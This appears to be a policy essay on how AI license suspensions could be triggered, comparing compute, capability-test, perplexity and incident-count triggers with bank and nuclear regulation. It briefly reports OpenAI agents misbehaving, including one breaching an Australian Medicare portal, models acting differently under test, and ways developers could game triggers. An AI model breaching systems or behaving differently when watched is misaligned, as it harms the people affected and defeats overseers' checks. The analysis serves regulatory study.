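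The blueprint relies partly on liability, with no blanket protection for companies whose models cause severe harm. Khan notes that it states this as a single principle and does not work out the legal standard. Liability can make developers more careful, but it is a poor substitute for suspension when the damage would exceed what a company could pay.

| | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft | OpenAI's blueprint |
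|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if Commerce asks | CAISI cannot |
| When a judge examines the evidence | After a final order | Before the suspension | No suspension to review |
| If officials do nothing | The model stays available | The model stays available | The developer can release it after the deadline |

Under all three, official inaction favors the developer. The remaining ways of combining triggers with discretion mostly differ in how far they change that.

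### Triggers that the developer can rebut

A rebuttable trigger suspends a license unless the developer shows that it shouldn't. For frontier AI it might work like this:

1. A licensed model scores above a capability threshold on a named test.
2. The developer has 14 days to show that its safeguards keep the danger acceptably low.
3. The regulator accepts or rejects the developer's evidence.
4. If the regulator has not accepted it by day 15, the license is suspended automatically.

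The last step is important because an official who wants to spare a popular model has to sign a decision that the model is safe enough, instead of ignoring the problem. The burden of proof also falls on the developer.

The FRONTIER Act uses this method for verifiers. If a model fails to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation, the verifier that approved it loses its license unless it can show that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes, and that the model fell short because the developer didn't make them. This gives verifiers a reason to report problems, but it may also encourage them to recommend every fix they can think of so that they have a defense later.

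The main danger is that the regulator will get used to accepting rebuttals. In the earlier worked example, the trigger would fire on 135 of every 1,000 cases, 40 of them dangerous and 95 safe. If developers of safe models rebut it successfully 80% of the time, the regulator avoids 76 wrongful suspensions, which prevents 380 units of loss at 5 units each. Failing to suspend a dangerous model causes a loss of 100 units, so the benefit is outweighed if the regulator wrongly accepts rebuttals in more than 3.8 of the 40 dangerous cases, or 9.5%.

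That standard is hard to meet, because a developer whose best-selling model is at stake will hire excellent experts whether or not the model is safe. Legislators could make the test for a rebuttal stricter, but if it required proof that a model could never cause harm, no developer could pass it and the trigger would become fully automatic.

### Triggers that only open a review

A review-only trigger requires someone to examine a model but leaves the license in force. Because a false alarm takes up only some staff time, legislators can set the threshold much lower than they would for a suspension.

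The FRONTIER Act has several triggers of this kind. If new information undermines a verifier's earlier conclusion that a developer was managing its risks acceptably, the verifier must report this within seven days. The developer then has seven days to explain how it will respond, and the verifier has another seven to judge whether that is enough. Both documents must reach the Under Secretary within 21 days of the developer receiving the report. The Under Secretary can also demand an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident.

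These reviews could easily become a substitute for action, with a regulator under pressure ordering one after another while the model stays in service.

Frequent false alarms make this worse. With the same invented figures, 95 of the 135 reviews, or 70%, would be of safe models, and a lower threshold would raise that share. Reviewers who nearly always find no problem may start checking less carefully.

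A review deadline helps only if the regulator must act when it passes. The law could require the regulator, by a certain date, to suspend the model, restrict it or publish its reasons for doing neither. Written reasons are also worth requiring because an official would find them awkward to defend if the model later caused a disaster.

### A ladder of rising consequences

A graduated trigger starts with mild measures and adds harsher ones if the problem gets worse. US banking law has a ladder of this kind, with restrictions that tighten as a bank's capital falls. An invented version for AI licenses could count serious security incidents within twelve months:

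| Incidents | Automatic consequence |
|---|---|
| One | An outside assessment within 14 days |
| Two | No new customers until the developer fixes the problem |
| Three | The developer must disable the ability involved |
| Four | Suspension |

Officials are less likely to reverse a mild step than a severe one. Early steps also give customers time to prepare a backup, and give a new regulator practice, before a full suspension.

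The FRONTIER Act contains parts of an escalating enforcement process, but no step leads automatically to the next. After each regular assessment, the developer has 14 days to respond to the verifier's recommendations and 30 days to report to the Under Secretary. A serious enough danger leads to a referral, and the Secretary can then restrict the model, suspend it for up to 45 days, and follow with a 90-day order. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to file the responses, but no specific penalty for filing them and ignoring the advice. A developer could therefore keep ignoring the advice without facing restrictions until someone decided that catastrophe was imminent.

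Even a fully automatic ladder depends on danger growing gradually enough for each step to serve as a warning. Bank capital can disappear quickly, but supervisors can watch it decline. A new AI model's first incident might be catastrophic, and it would trigger only the first step, an outside assessment within 14 days. The ladder also gives officials a reason to classify the first incident as minor, especially if they know that recording it makes a later suspension more likely.

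Legislators could deal with sudden danger by making each step a minimum response, which the regulator could exceed but not reduce. A developer with three incidents could not persuade the regulator to require only an assessment, but the regulator could suspend a model after one incident, or after none if the evidence was alarming enough.

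## Whether triggers can be measured and resist gaming

An automatic suspension that the regulator cannot reduce helps only if its trigger tracks the danger. Nobody can measure danger directly, so a trigger has to use a proxy, such as training compute, a test score or a count of incidents. A proxy can be inaccurate even when everyone is honest, and it usually becomes less accurate once a company stands to lose money because of it.

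Economists call the second problem Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he said that a statistical pattern tends to collapse when a government relies on it for control. For example, if a central bank tries to restrain inflation by holding down one measure of the money supply, banks find ways to lend that the measure doesn't count, and the measure's link to inflation weakens.

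US regulators tested new diesel cars in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen wrote software that recognized the test from signs such as a steering wheel that never turned, and ran the emissions controls fully only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen put the software in about 11 million cars and avoided detection for roughly six years. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions in 2014 by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. The official test was precise, public and the same for every car, which is roughly what people ask of an automatic trigger.

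### Compute

The figure of 10^26 operations in the California and New York laws counts the additions and multiplications that computers perform while training a model. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) by the number of tokens (word fragments) it reads in training, and by six. A model with 1 trillion parameters that reads 17 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 10^26 operations. On 25,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, training would take about 116 days.

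Developers know in advance how much compute a training run will use, and an inspector can check the figure against chip purchases and electricity bills. But compute doesn't directly measure what a model can do. Epoch AI explains that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed fell by a factor of three each year, an ability that took 10^26 operations today would take about 3 × 10^25 next year and 10^25 the year after. A dangerous model could then fall below the threshold even if no one was trying to evade it.

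On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released this year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that a 10^26 threshold used alone could miss capable models and had left the Hugging Face hack outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) points out that the disclosure also covers the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply that McCandlish said only "most", so the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

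Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25. McCandlish expects this to bring in more of Anthropic's models than of its competitors', because the company believes it trains more efficiently. At the invented rate above, a tenfold cut would keep the threshold useful for only about two more years. As chips get cheaper, a lower threshold also covers more small companies whose models are far from the frontier.

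These errors matter much less when compute is used only to determine who must file reports and submit to tests, because a safe developer caught by mistake then loses some staff time rather than its product. Gaming also matters less, although it will happen. French companies cluster at 49 employees because a batch of labor rules applies from 50, and some AI developers would surely stop at 9.9 × 10^25 operations. Others could train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or build on someone else's model. Legislators could make this harder by counting all the compute a company uses in a year, since experiments and synthetic data use a lot of it even when each training run is small.

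Compute makes a sensible automatic trigger in one case, when a developer exceeds the training limit in its license. If a developer licensed to train with up to 10^26 operations continues to twice that amount, it has broken a term it knew about, and the regulator doesn't need to know how dangerous the model is to stop the run.

### Tests of what a model can do

Capability tests are at least meant to measure the danger itself. On December 1, 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of its hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, in which a model tries to take over a simulated company network without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the test with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier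 networks, Zero Energy has no weak path for models to find.

| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

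A developer facing suspension would have several objections to this test. AISI's summary, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), notes that the results do not describe the public versions because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the simulated company had no security team watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. These objections are fair, but they don't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

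A trigger written in December 2025 would predate any model that could finish an attack like AISI's earlier test, The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding three times in ten tries. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3.

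A law that suspended any model after a single success would have suspended Mythos Preview in April, and GPT-5.5 as well. That wouldn't clearly have been a mistake, since many real companies have networks as small and weakly defended as the simulated one. A law that required success in most attempts would have suspended the second version of Mythos Preview but not the first. By November, though, neither law would have distinguished a model that could sometimes break into a weak network from one that could reliably break into a hardened one.

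Legislators who wanted to stop only the second kind would have had no test to name, because AISI built Zero Energy after April (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The law could have referred to whatever test AISI considered its hardest. That would have kept the trigger up to date but let AISI decide how hard the trigger was to trip.

AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, OpenAI released the model about a week later, and AISI published its results on December 1. A trigger tied to the test result could have stopped the release, but one tied to publication would have fired after customers had the model.

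A trigger based on hacking scores must specify the test, because GPT-6 Astra's scores vary widely from one test to another. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges in one set, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, gives the model's scores on three other tests. The last column of the table applies a hypothetical trigger that suspends any model scoring above 70%.

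| Test | GPT-6 Astra's score | License suspended? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | 100% of completed runs | Yes |
| ExploitBench | 100% | Yes |
| ExploitGym | 42.4% | No |
| ExploitBench, rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months | 39.0% | No |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | 38% | No |

OpenAI used the rebuilt version of ExploitBench because the original no longer distinguished between strong models. The model's score may have dropped on the new version partly because its training data already described the older flaws. A test named in a statute would become outdated in the same way unless someone had the authority to replace its questions.

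A trigger can also fail because its threshold is too high to reach. According to Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test that developers used for years, contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. A trigger set at 95% would have looked cautious in 2020, when the best model scored 43.9%, but it could never have fired.

A trigger based only on tests with safeguards on, or only on tests with them off, would sometimes suspend the wrong model. OpenAI reports that, with safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes Astra appear much safer. With safeguards off, however, Astra breaks into a hardened network every time and Sol never does. The comparison with safeguards on matters more for a model that the public uses through the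 developer's servers, and the one with safeguards off matters more for a model that somebody might steal or learn to jailbreak.

A model's test result can depend on the tools it is given. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the consultancy tested how well 18 models could break into a live network, only Claude Mythos finished, but adding a cheap piece of software then closed the gap. A developer could therefore keep a model under a threshold by testing it with poor tools. Even an honest developer's model could pass the test and then cross the threshold when a customer adds better tools.

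**A model can escape a trigger by luck.** If a trigger fires when a model succeeds in more than half of ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 60% will escape it about 37% of the time. If the developer may run the test three times and submit the lowest score, the chance of escape rises to about 75%. Requiring 100 attempts would cut the chance of escape on a single test to about 3%. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 a run, 100 attempts would cost around $17,000, a small sum for a large developer. A rule against submitting only the lowest score is harder to enforce, because a developer can run the test in private first.

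Models may also behave differently under test than in ordinary use, so even a well-designed test can give the wrong answer.

Hacking is probably the easiest dangerous ability to score, because testers only have to check whether the model took over the network. For biological weapons, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes having novices carry out a simulation of the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and comparing their results. The outcome depends on which novices take part and how much time they get. This test also takes much longer than scoring hacking, so a trigger that relied on it could leave a model in service for months while the test ran.

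### A threshold that depends on a forecast

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, which applies if the speed-up is either observed or expected. In an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, the company said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It did not base this conclusion on what it had observed in current models.

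METR estimated that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as before, and said that the company's August risk report understated the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily check who was right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Deciding whether Anthropic had reached the threshold required a forecast of the company's progress, even though the threshold looks like a fixed line. Removing the word "expected" would make the threshold easier to measure, but it would then fire only after the acceleration had happened. In this case, judgment led the company to declare the threshold met earlier than observation alone would have, but it did so under a policy it wrote itself. A company that would lose its license by making the same forecast would have a strong incentive to forecast slower progress.

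### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that might avoid the problems of individual tests. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen before, and a lower value is better, as Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, explains. Developers usually report its logarithm, called the loss:

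loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Each *p* is the probability the model gave the token that came next, and perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. If a model gave each of those tokens a probability of one half, its loss would be 0.693 and its perplexity would be 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measured its models' loss on its own internal code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-6.2 Astra has 0.761, and an unreleased model from November has 0.732. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be.

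Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to compare their models on perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. He suggests "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone for monitoring is a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. The promises would be voluntary, but a legislature could turn such a limit into an automatic trigger fairly directly.

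Perplexity has advantages as a trigger metric. It covers abilities that nobody thought to test for, it doesn't hit a ceiling as MMLU did, and the developer can measure it before later stages of training make the model more capable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural metric for limits.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three drawbacks of basing a limit on it. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, presents the drawbacks and the figures.

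**It misses reinforcement learning.** In this later stage of training, models attempt tasks such as coding and science problems and learn from the results. The table compares four OpenAI models by loss and by Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
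| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5. METR found the opposite mismatch in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall roughly 4 to 10 times faster but capability scores did not rise correspondingly faster. Mowshowitz also observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

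**Loss is easy to game.** A developer can make the loss look worse by changing how it ends pretraining, adding another training goal, or letting the format of the text used to measure loss differ from that of the training data. After reinforcement learning, the finished model can still be just as good. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this costs the developer almost nothing. To make a model look weaker on a broad capability index, the developer would have to make the product worse or lie, and an auditor might catch the lie.

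**Capping pretraining could push developers toward riskier methods.** They could train smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach bad behavior. Anthropic audited four models from its latest generation for misaligned behavior, scoring them on a scale where lower is better. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, and the scores improved with size to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, and four models from one company are too few to show that larger models are generally safer.

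Critics had already made some of these points on the day of Pachocki's proposal. In a comment on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Zach Stein-Perlman said a developer could easily manipulate perplexity without hurting the abilities it cares about. Manheim replied that most other plausible measures are easier to manipulate, but he agreed that a developer that set out to manipulate perplexity could do so trivially.

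Manheim's own complaint was about comparing losses between companies. Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers the average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 210. If the first splits it into 280 tokens and the second into 350, their average losses are 0.75 and 0.60. A rule that stops models below 0.70 would stop only the second. OpenAI staff answered that this is easy to adjust for, and they are probably right, since dividing by characters instead of tokens would fix it. A statute would have to specify the adjustment and the text that every company uses. Anthropic's published figures run from 0.313 down to 0.225, so they clearly aren't on the same scale as OpenAI's.

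Kaplan makes the stronger case about a limit on loss alone, though Pachocki did not propose one. But the capability scores Kaplan prefers also have weaknesses. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal setup and OpenAI's models in their public one, so the index isn't fully comparable between companies either. The risk of losing customers discourages developers from making a model look weak, but mainly when the model is on sale. A developer that uses a model only internally, to speed up its own research, doesn't face that risk and could test the model with poor tools to lower its score.

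Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. With those evaluators in place, loss would work reasonably well as a trigger for review only, because they could notice if somebody had inflated it. Using all these measures to decide on suspension would require a formula for combining them or an official to weigh them.

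### Counting incidents

A trigger that counts past incidents depends on someone noticing and reporting them, though it seems to avoid forecasts and disputed tests. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16, 2026, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. If every case counted, a trigger set at three incidents in a year would have suspended the company several times. Developers that published fewer cases may have had safer models or may have looked less carefully, and a regulator couldn't tell which from the count.

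The delay can be long even for an incident that involves a government. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A regulator counting incidents would have missed this one for about three months.

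Invented figures for two developers show how the trigger could punish the wrong one:

| One year | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happen | 5 | 40 |
| Share the developer finds | 80% | 5% |
| Incidents reported | 4 | 2 |
| Suspended after three? | Yes | No |

Developer B has eight times as many incidents as Developer A but keeps its license because it hardly looks for them. Developer A would notice that it could also avoid suspension by cutting its monitoring until it found only 40% of its incidents, since it would then report only two.

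A legal duty to report doesn't fix this, because both developers in the table already report everything they find. It helps only with companies that find incidents and hide them. The law would also have to require developers to look for incidents, for instance by keeping records of what their agents do and letting outside auditors examine a random sample. If auditors found half of the incidents that each developer had missed, the expected totals would be 4.5 for Developer A and 21 for Developer B. The trigger would then suspend B, but it would still suspend A too. Counting incidents per million hours of use would be fairer to a developer with many customers. Weighting them by seriousness would help more, but it would require more judgment.

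It is also hard to deter developers from hiding an incident that would trigger a suspension. Suppose a developer with two incidents on record discovers a third, which would trigger a suspension costing it $3 billion. If it hides the incident, it has a 20% chance of being caught and both suspended and fined. Reporting is cheaper on average only if 0.2 × ($3 billion + fine) is more than $3 billion, so the fine has to exceed $12 billion.

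To encourage reporting, US aviation regulators usually waive the fine or suspension for a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to a confidential program run by NASA, with exceptions for accidents and crimes. An AI law could similarly count only incidents that someone other than the developer discovers or that the developer reports late. Developers would then have a reason to look for them. But a company with a dangerous model could avoid automatic suspension by promptly reporting each incident, so the regulator would still need a separate power to act on what the reports contained.

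A trigger for late reporting is easier to measure than one based on the incidents themselves, because it depends mainly on dates. Lawyers would still argue about when the reporting period began. If it begins when the developer learns of an incident, developers benefit from not knowing, so the law should probably start it when a developer with reasonable monitoring would have known.

Legislators could avoid most arguments over small incidents by counting only disasters on the scale the FRONTIER Act describes, but the trigger would then fire only after dozens of people had been hurt. Even a count of smaller incidents lags behind the danger, much as bank capital lags behind a bank's troubles, because a new model can be very dangerous before anything has gone wrong.

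### Rushing to beat the trigger

An accurate trigger that nobody tampers with can still make things worse if people can anticipate it. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker to calm investors in its stock market. It automatically halted trading for 15 minutes if the main index fell 5%, and closed the market for the day if the index fell 7%.

On January 4, the first trading day under the rule, the market hit both limits. It hit both again on January 7 and closed within half an hour of opening. After the 15-minute halt that morning, the market's loss grew from 5% to 7% within a minute or two of trading. Investors who feared being locked in had strong reason to sell before the market closed. Regulators suspended the rule that night, after four trading days. Prices were also falling for other reasons, so nobody can say exactly how much of the selling the rule caused.

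The two Chinese limits were unusually close together. US stock trading halts at falls of 7%, 13% and 20%. The market reached the first limit four times in March 2020 but never the second, even though investors were at least as frightened as those in China had been.

A developer that sees its model's scores approaching a threshold might rush in a similar way. It could release the model before the official test, sign up as many customers as possible, or publish the full model for download, which no suspension can undo. Criminals who expected a suspension would also have a reason to use the model before it went offline. If evaluators also test on a fixed schedule, such as the 180 days that Anthropic's draft bill proposes, a developer can add new abilities the day after one test and sell them for almost six months before the next.

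Requiring permission before release is the easiest way to prevent a rush, because finishing early then gains the developer nothing. After release, a regulator could run tests at unannounced times, and a suspicious result could automatically freeze new customers while the regulator checked it. A trigger with several steps should leave enough room between them for someone to respond, which the Chinese trigger did not.

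### Whether discretion avoids these problems

Supporters of triggers can reply that a regulator with discretion would have to rely on the same evidence. In June it would have known no more about the Medicare breach than anyone else outside OpenAI. It would see the same manipulated loss figures, and a developer could show it the same flattering test results. Poor measurement therefore favors discretion only to the extent that a person can detect the errors that would make a trigger give the wrong result.

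The size of that advantage strongly affects the break-even rate of forbearance. In the earlier worked example, gaming that cut only the trigger's catch rate, by 20 percentage points, raised the break-even rate from 19% to 42%. If gaming also cut the regulator's catch rate by 20 points, the break-even rate would be only about 25%.

A good regulator should be somewhat harder to fool than an automatic trigger. It can compare GPT-6 Astra's 38% on one test with its perfect record on another and ask why they differ. It can use better tools to run a new test the developer has not seen, much as the West Virginia researchers tested Volkswagen's cars outside the laboratory. It can also ask a developer that reports suspiciously few incidents how it looks for them. Each of these checks requires staff, access to the model and a willingness to distrust a convenient result. The statute would have to provide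 at least the staff and access.

A regulator can use the same freedom to explain away an accurate result. An automatic trigger would not have accounted for the disabled safeguards, the missing defenders or the setup error in AISI's test. An official who wanted a reason to wait could have truthfully cited any of them.

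## Whether regulators with discretion act when they should

Bank and nuclear regulators have often had good reasons to wait, and both have left long records of what they did. Both relied mostly on their own judgment at first, and automatic steps came later, after critics concluded that this judgment had failed. This makes the two industries the best available test of how common forbearance is.

### Savings and loans in the 1980s

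Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, made fixed-rate home loans lasting up to 30 years and funded them with deposits that customers could withdraw at short notice. When US interest rates rose above 10% around 1980, many thrifts had to pay depositors more than they earned on old mortgages. Much of the industry was insolvent if its assets were valued at market prices.

The Federal Home Loan Bank Board could have closed the insolvent thrifts, but its insurance fund had far too little money to repay their depositors, so it waited for interest rates to fall. Between 1980 and 1982 it cut the minimum capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) from 5% to 3%, and it loosened accounting rules so that weak thrifts looked healthier.

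Waiting was expensive because the owners of an insolvent thrift have nothing left to lose. Suppose a thrift owes depositors $100 million and has assets worth $95 million. If the government closes it today, the owners get nothing and the insurance fund loses $5 million. Now suppose it stays open and makes a bet with a 20% chance of gaining $30 million and an 80% chance of losing $15 million:

- **Owners:** a 20% chance of keeping $25 million, worth $5 million on average
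- **Insurance fund:** an 80% chance of losing $20 million, which costs $16 million on average

On average, the bet loses $6 million, but the owners gain $5 million and the fund loses $11 million.

Politicians also pressed for delay. In 1987, five senators who had received contributions from Charles Keating, the owner of Lincoln Savings, met regulators to discuss their examination of the thrift. Examiners in San Francisco recommended a takeover, but the Board took the case away from them and let Lincoln stay open until 1989. Its failure cost roughly $3 billion. Also in 1987, Congress gave the insurance fund less money than the administration wanted and told regulators to be lenient with thrifts in depressed regions.

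Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut, of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), later estimated that the crisis cost about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid $124 billion. Forbearance didn't cause the whole cost, since many thrifts were insolvent before anyone could have closed them.

In 1991, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 72 cases of commercial bank supervision. Its report, *Bank Supervision*, concluded that regulators should have used stronger measures in 37 of them, often because a bank knew about a problem and had not fixed it. Regulators had wide discretion and preferred to cooperate with troubled banks. GAO found that banks were more likely to improve when regulators took the strongest available action.

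That is a failure rate of 51%, far above the 19% at which discretion stopped being the better choice in the basic worked example. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the regulators usually took some action and GAO was judging them in hindsight. If weak measures achieved half as much as strong ones, the equivalent rate of forbearance would be about 26%. At that rate, the trigger is still the better choice in the basic case, but not where gaming raised the break-even rate to 42%.

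### A deadline for closing banks

In December 1991 Congress passed a law that requires "prompt corrective action" as a bank's capital falls. The statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1831o*, sorts banks into five categories. Regulators set most of the thresholds, but the one for "critically undercapitalized" must be at least 2% of a bank's assets. The table shows the regulators' main percentages but omits risk-adjusted ratios.

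| Category | Capital as a share of assets | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 5% or more | None, but no bank may pay a dividend that would make it undercapitalized |
| Adequately capitalized | 4% to 5% | The same |
| Undercapitalized | Below 4% | The bank must submit a recovery plan, generally within 45 days, and faces limits on growth, new branches and acquisitions |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 3% | The regulator must take at least one action from a list that includes forcing a sale of shares and dismissing directors; executives need approval for bonuses |
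| Critically undercapitalized | 2% or less | The regulator must put the bank into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days, or justify another course |

A receiver takes over a failed bank and sells or winds up its business. A regulator that wants an alternative to receivership after 90 days must document why it would work better and get the FDIC's agreement. The FDIC runs the insurance fund, so it has a reason to refuse. The permission expires after another 90 days unless the regulator makes a new determination.

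A stricter deadline applies if the bank is still critically undercapitalized, on average, during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it reached that level. The regulator must then appoint a receiver unless the bank is solvent, is following its recovery plan, has sustainable earnings and is reducing its share of bad loans. For this exception to apply, the heads of both agencies must also certify that the bank is viable and not expected to fail, which few officials would want to do if they had doubts about the bank.

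Regulators have more freedom to be strict than to be lenient. If they find that a bank is unsafe for reasons other than capital, they can treat it as if it were in a lower category, though this power doesn't let them close it. The law gives them no matching power to move a weak bank up a category.

When a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than a set amount, now normally $50 million, the regulator's inspector general must determine why and report on how well the regulator supervised the bank. The public can request the report. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has no similar requirement for cases in which the Secretary of Commerce declines to suspend a model that later causes a disaster.

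### Whether the law reduced losses

At first the law seemed to work. The number of banks and thrifts in the three lowest categories fell from 1,235 in 1992 to 14 in 2005, and regulators generally followed the required steps in the cases that GAO (2007) reviewed. But GAO attributed the fall partly to a strong economy. Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques (2001) tried to separate the law's effect from the economy's, and found that banks raised their capital in response to the law without taking on more credit risk to compensate.

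The financial crisis was a much harder test. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) reports that more than 300 banks and thrifts failed between 2007 and mid-2011, costing the insurance fund almost $60 billion. American Banker's *GAO* reports that losses at failed banks that had gone through the process were not much smaller than at those that hadn't. Trouble usually appears in a bank's loans, earnings or management before it reduces capital, so a bank might be beyond saving by the time the trigger fired.

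GAO's comparison can't show how many failures the law prevented, because it covers only banks that failed. A bank that raised money to stay out of the lower categories would be a success for the law but would not appear in the comparison. Still, losses reached $60 billion under a law designed to minimize them. Rebel Cole and Lawrence White (2017) estimated that closing the failed banks earlier would have saved more than a third of the cost.

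An official can defeat a trigger without formally waiving it. In May 2008 the thrift IndyMac received $18 million from its parent company. Darrel Dochow, a senior official at the Office of Thrift Supervision, let it count the money as if it had arrived before the end of March, which kept it in the top category. IndyMac failed in July and cost the insurance fund more than $10 billion. Dochow had also helped take the Lincoln Savings case away from the San Francisco examiners in the 1980s.

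In 1991 GAO proposed a "tripwire" system that would force regulators to act on specific unsafe practices as well as low capital. Congress wrote part of this into another section of the 1991 law, but in 1994 it let regulators issue the standards as guidelines, which they may choose not to enforce. In 2011 GAO again recommended triggers based on unsafe practices.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023, after depositors withdrew $42 billion in a single day, without ever setting off the capital triggers. Its capital was about 8% of its assets at the end of 2022, above the 5% needed for the top category. But the bank had bought long-term bonds before interest rates rose, and those it planned to hold until they matured had lost about $15 billion in value. Accounting rules let it leave that loss out of its capital. Counting it would have wiped out nearly all of the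 bank's total equity of about $16 billion.

Supervisors had noticed many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors began preparing an enforcement agreement in August 2022 but had not finished it seven months later. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded in its own review that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's vulnerabilities as it grew and had not done enough about those they found. Michael Barr, who led the review, said supervisors had "failed to take forceful enough action" (Zahn, 2023, *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank*).

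This is about as clear a case of forbearance as an outsider could find, since the regulator admitted it. It is also weak evidence for capital triggers, because the supervisors knew things that the official ratio left out, and a more forceful agency with the same discretion could have limited the bank's growth or made it reduce its exposure to interest rates.

A trigger tied to the number of unresolved findings might have worked better. If the law had frozen a bank's growth once it had, say, 20 unresolved findings, Silicon Valley Bank would have reached the limit. However, supervisors might have withheld the twentieth finding if they knew it would cause a public crisis.

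### Nuclear plants get colored grades

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used to grade each nuclear plant every 12 to 24 months, largely on inspectors' judgments, and its senior managers put the worst performers on a watch list. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006) describes complaints from the industry and others that the grades were subjective, varied between regions and led to no clear response. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process* notes that the Dresden plant in Illinois was on the watch list for nearly eight of the system's last ten years.

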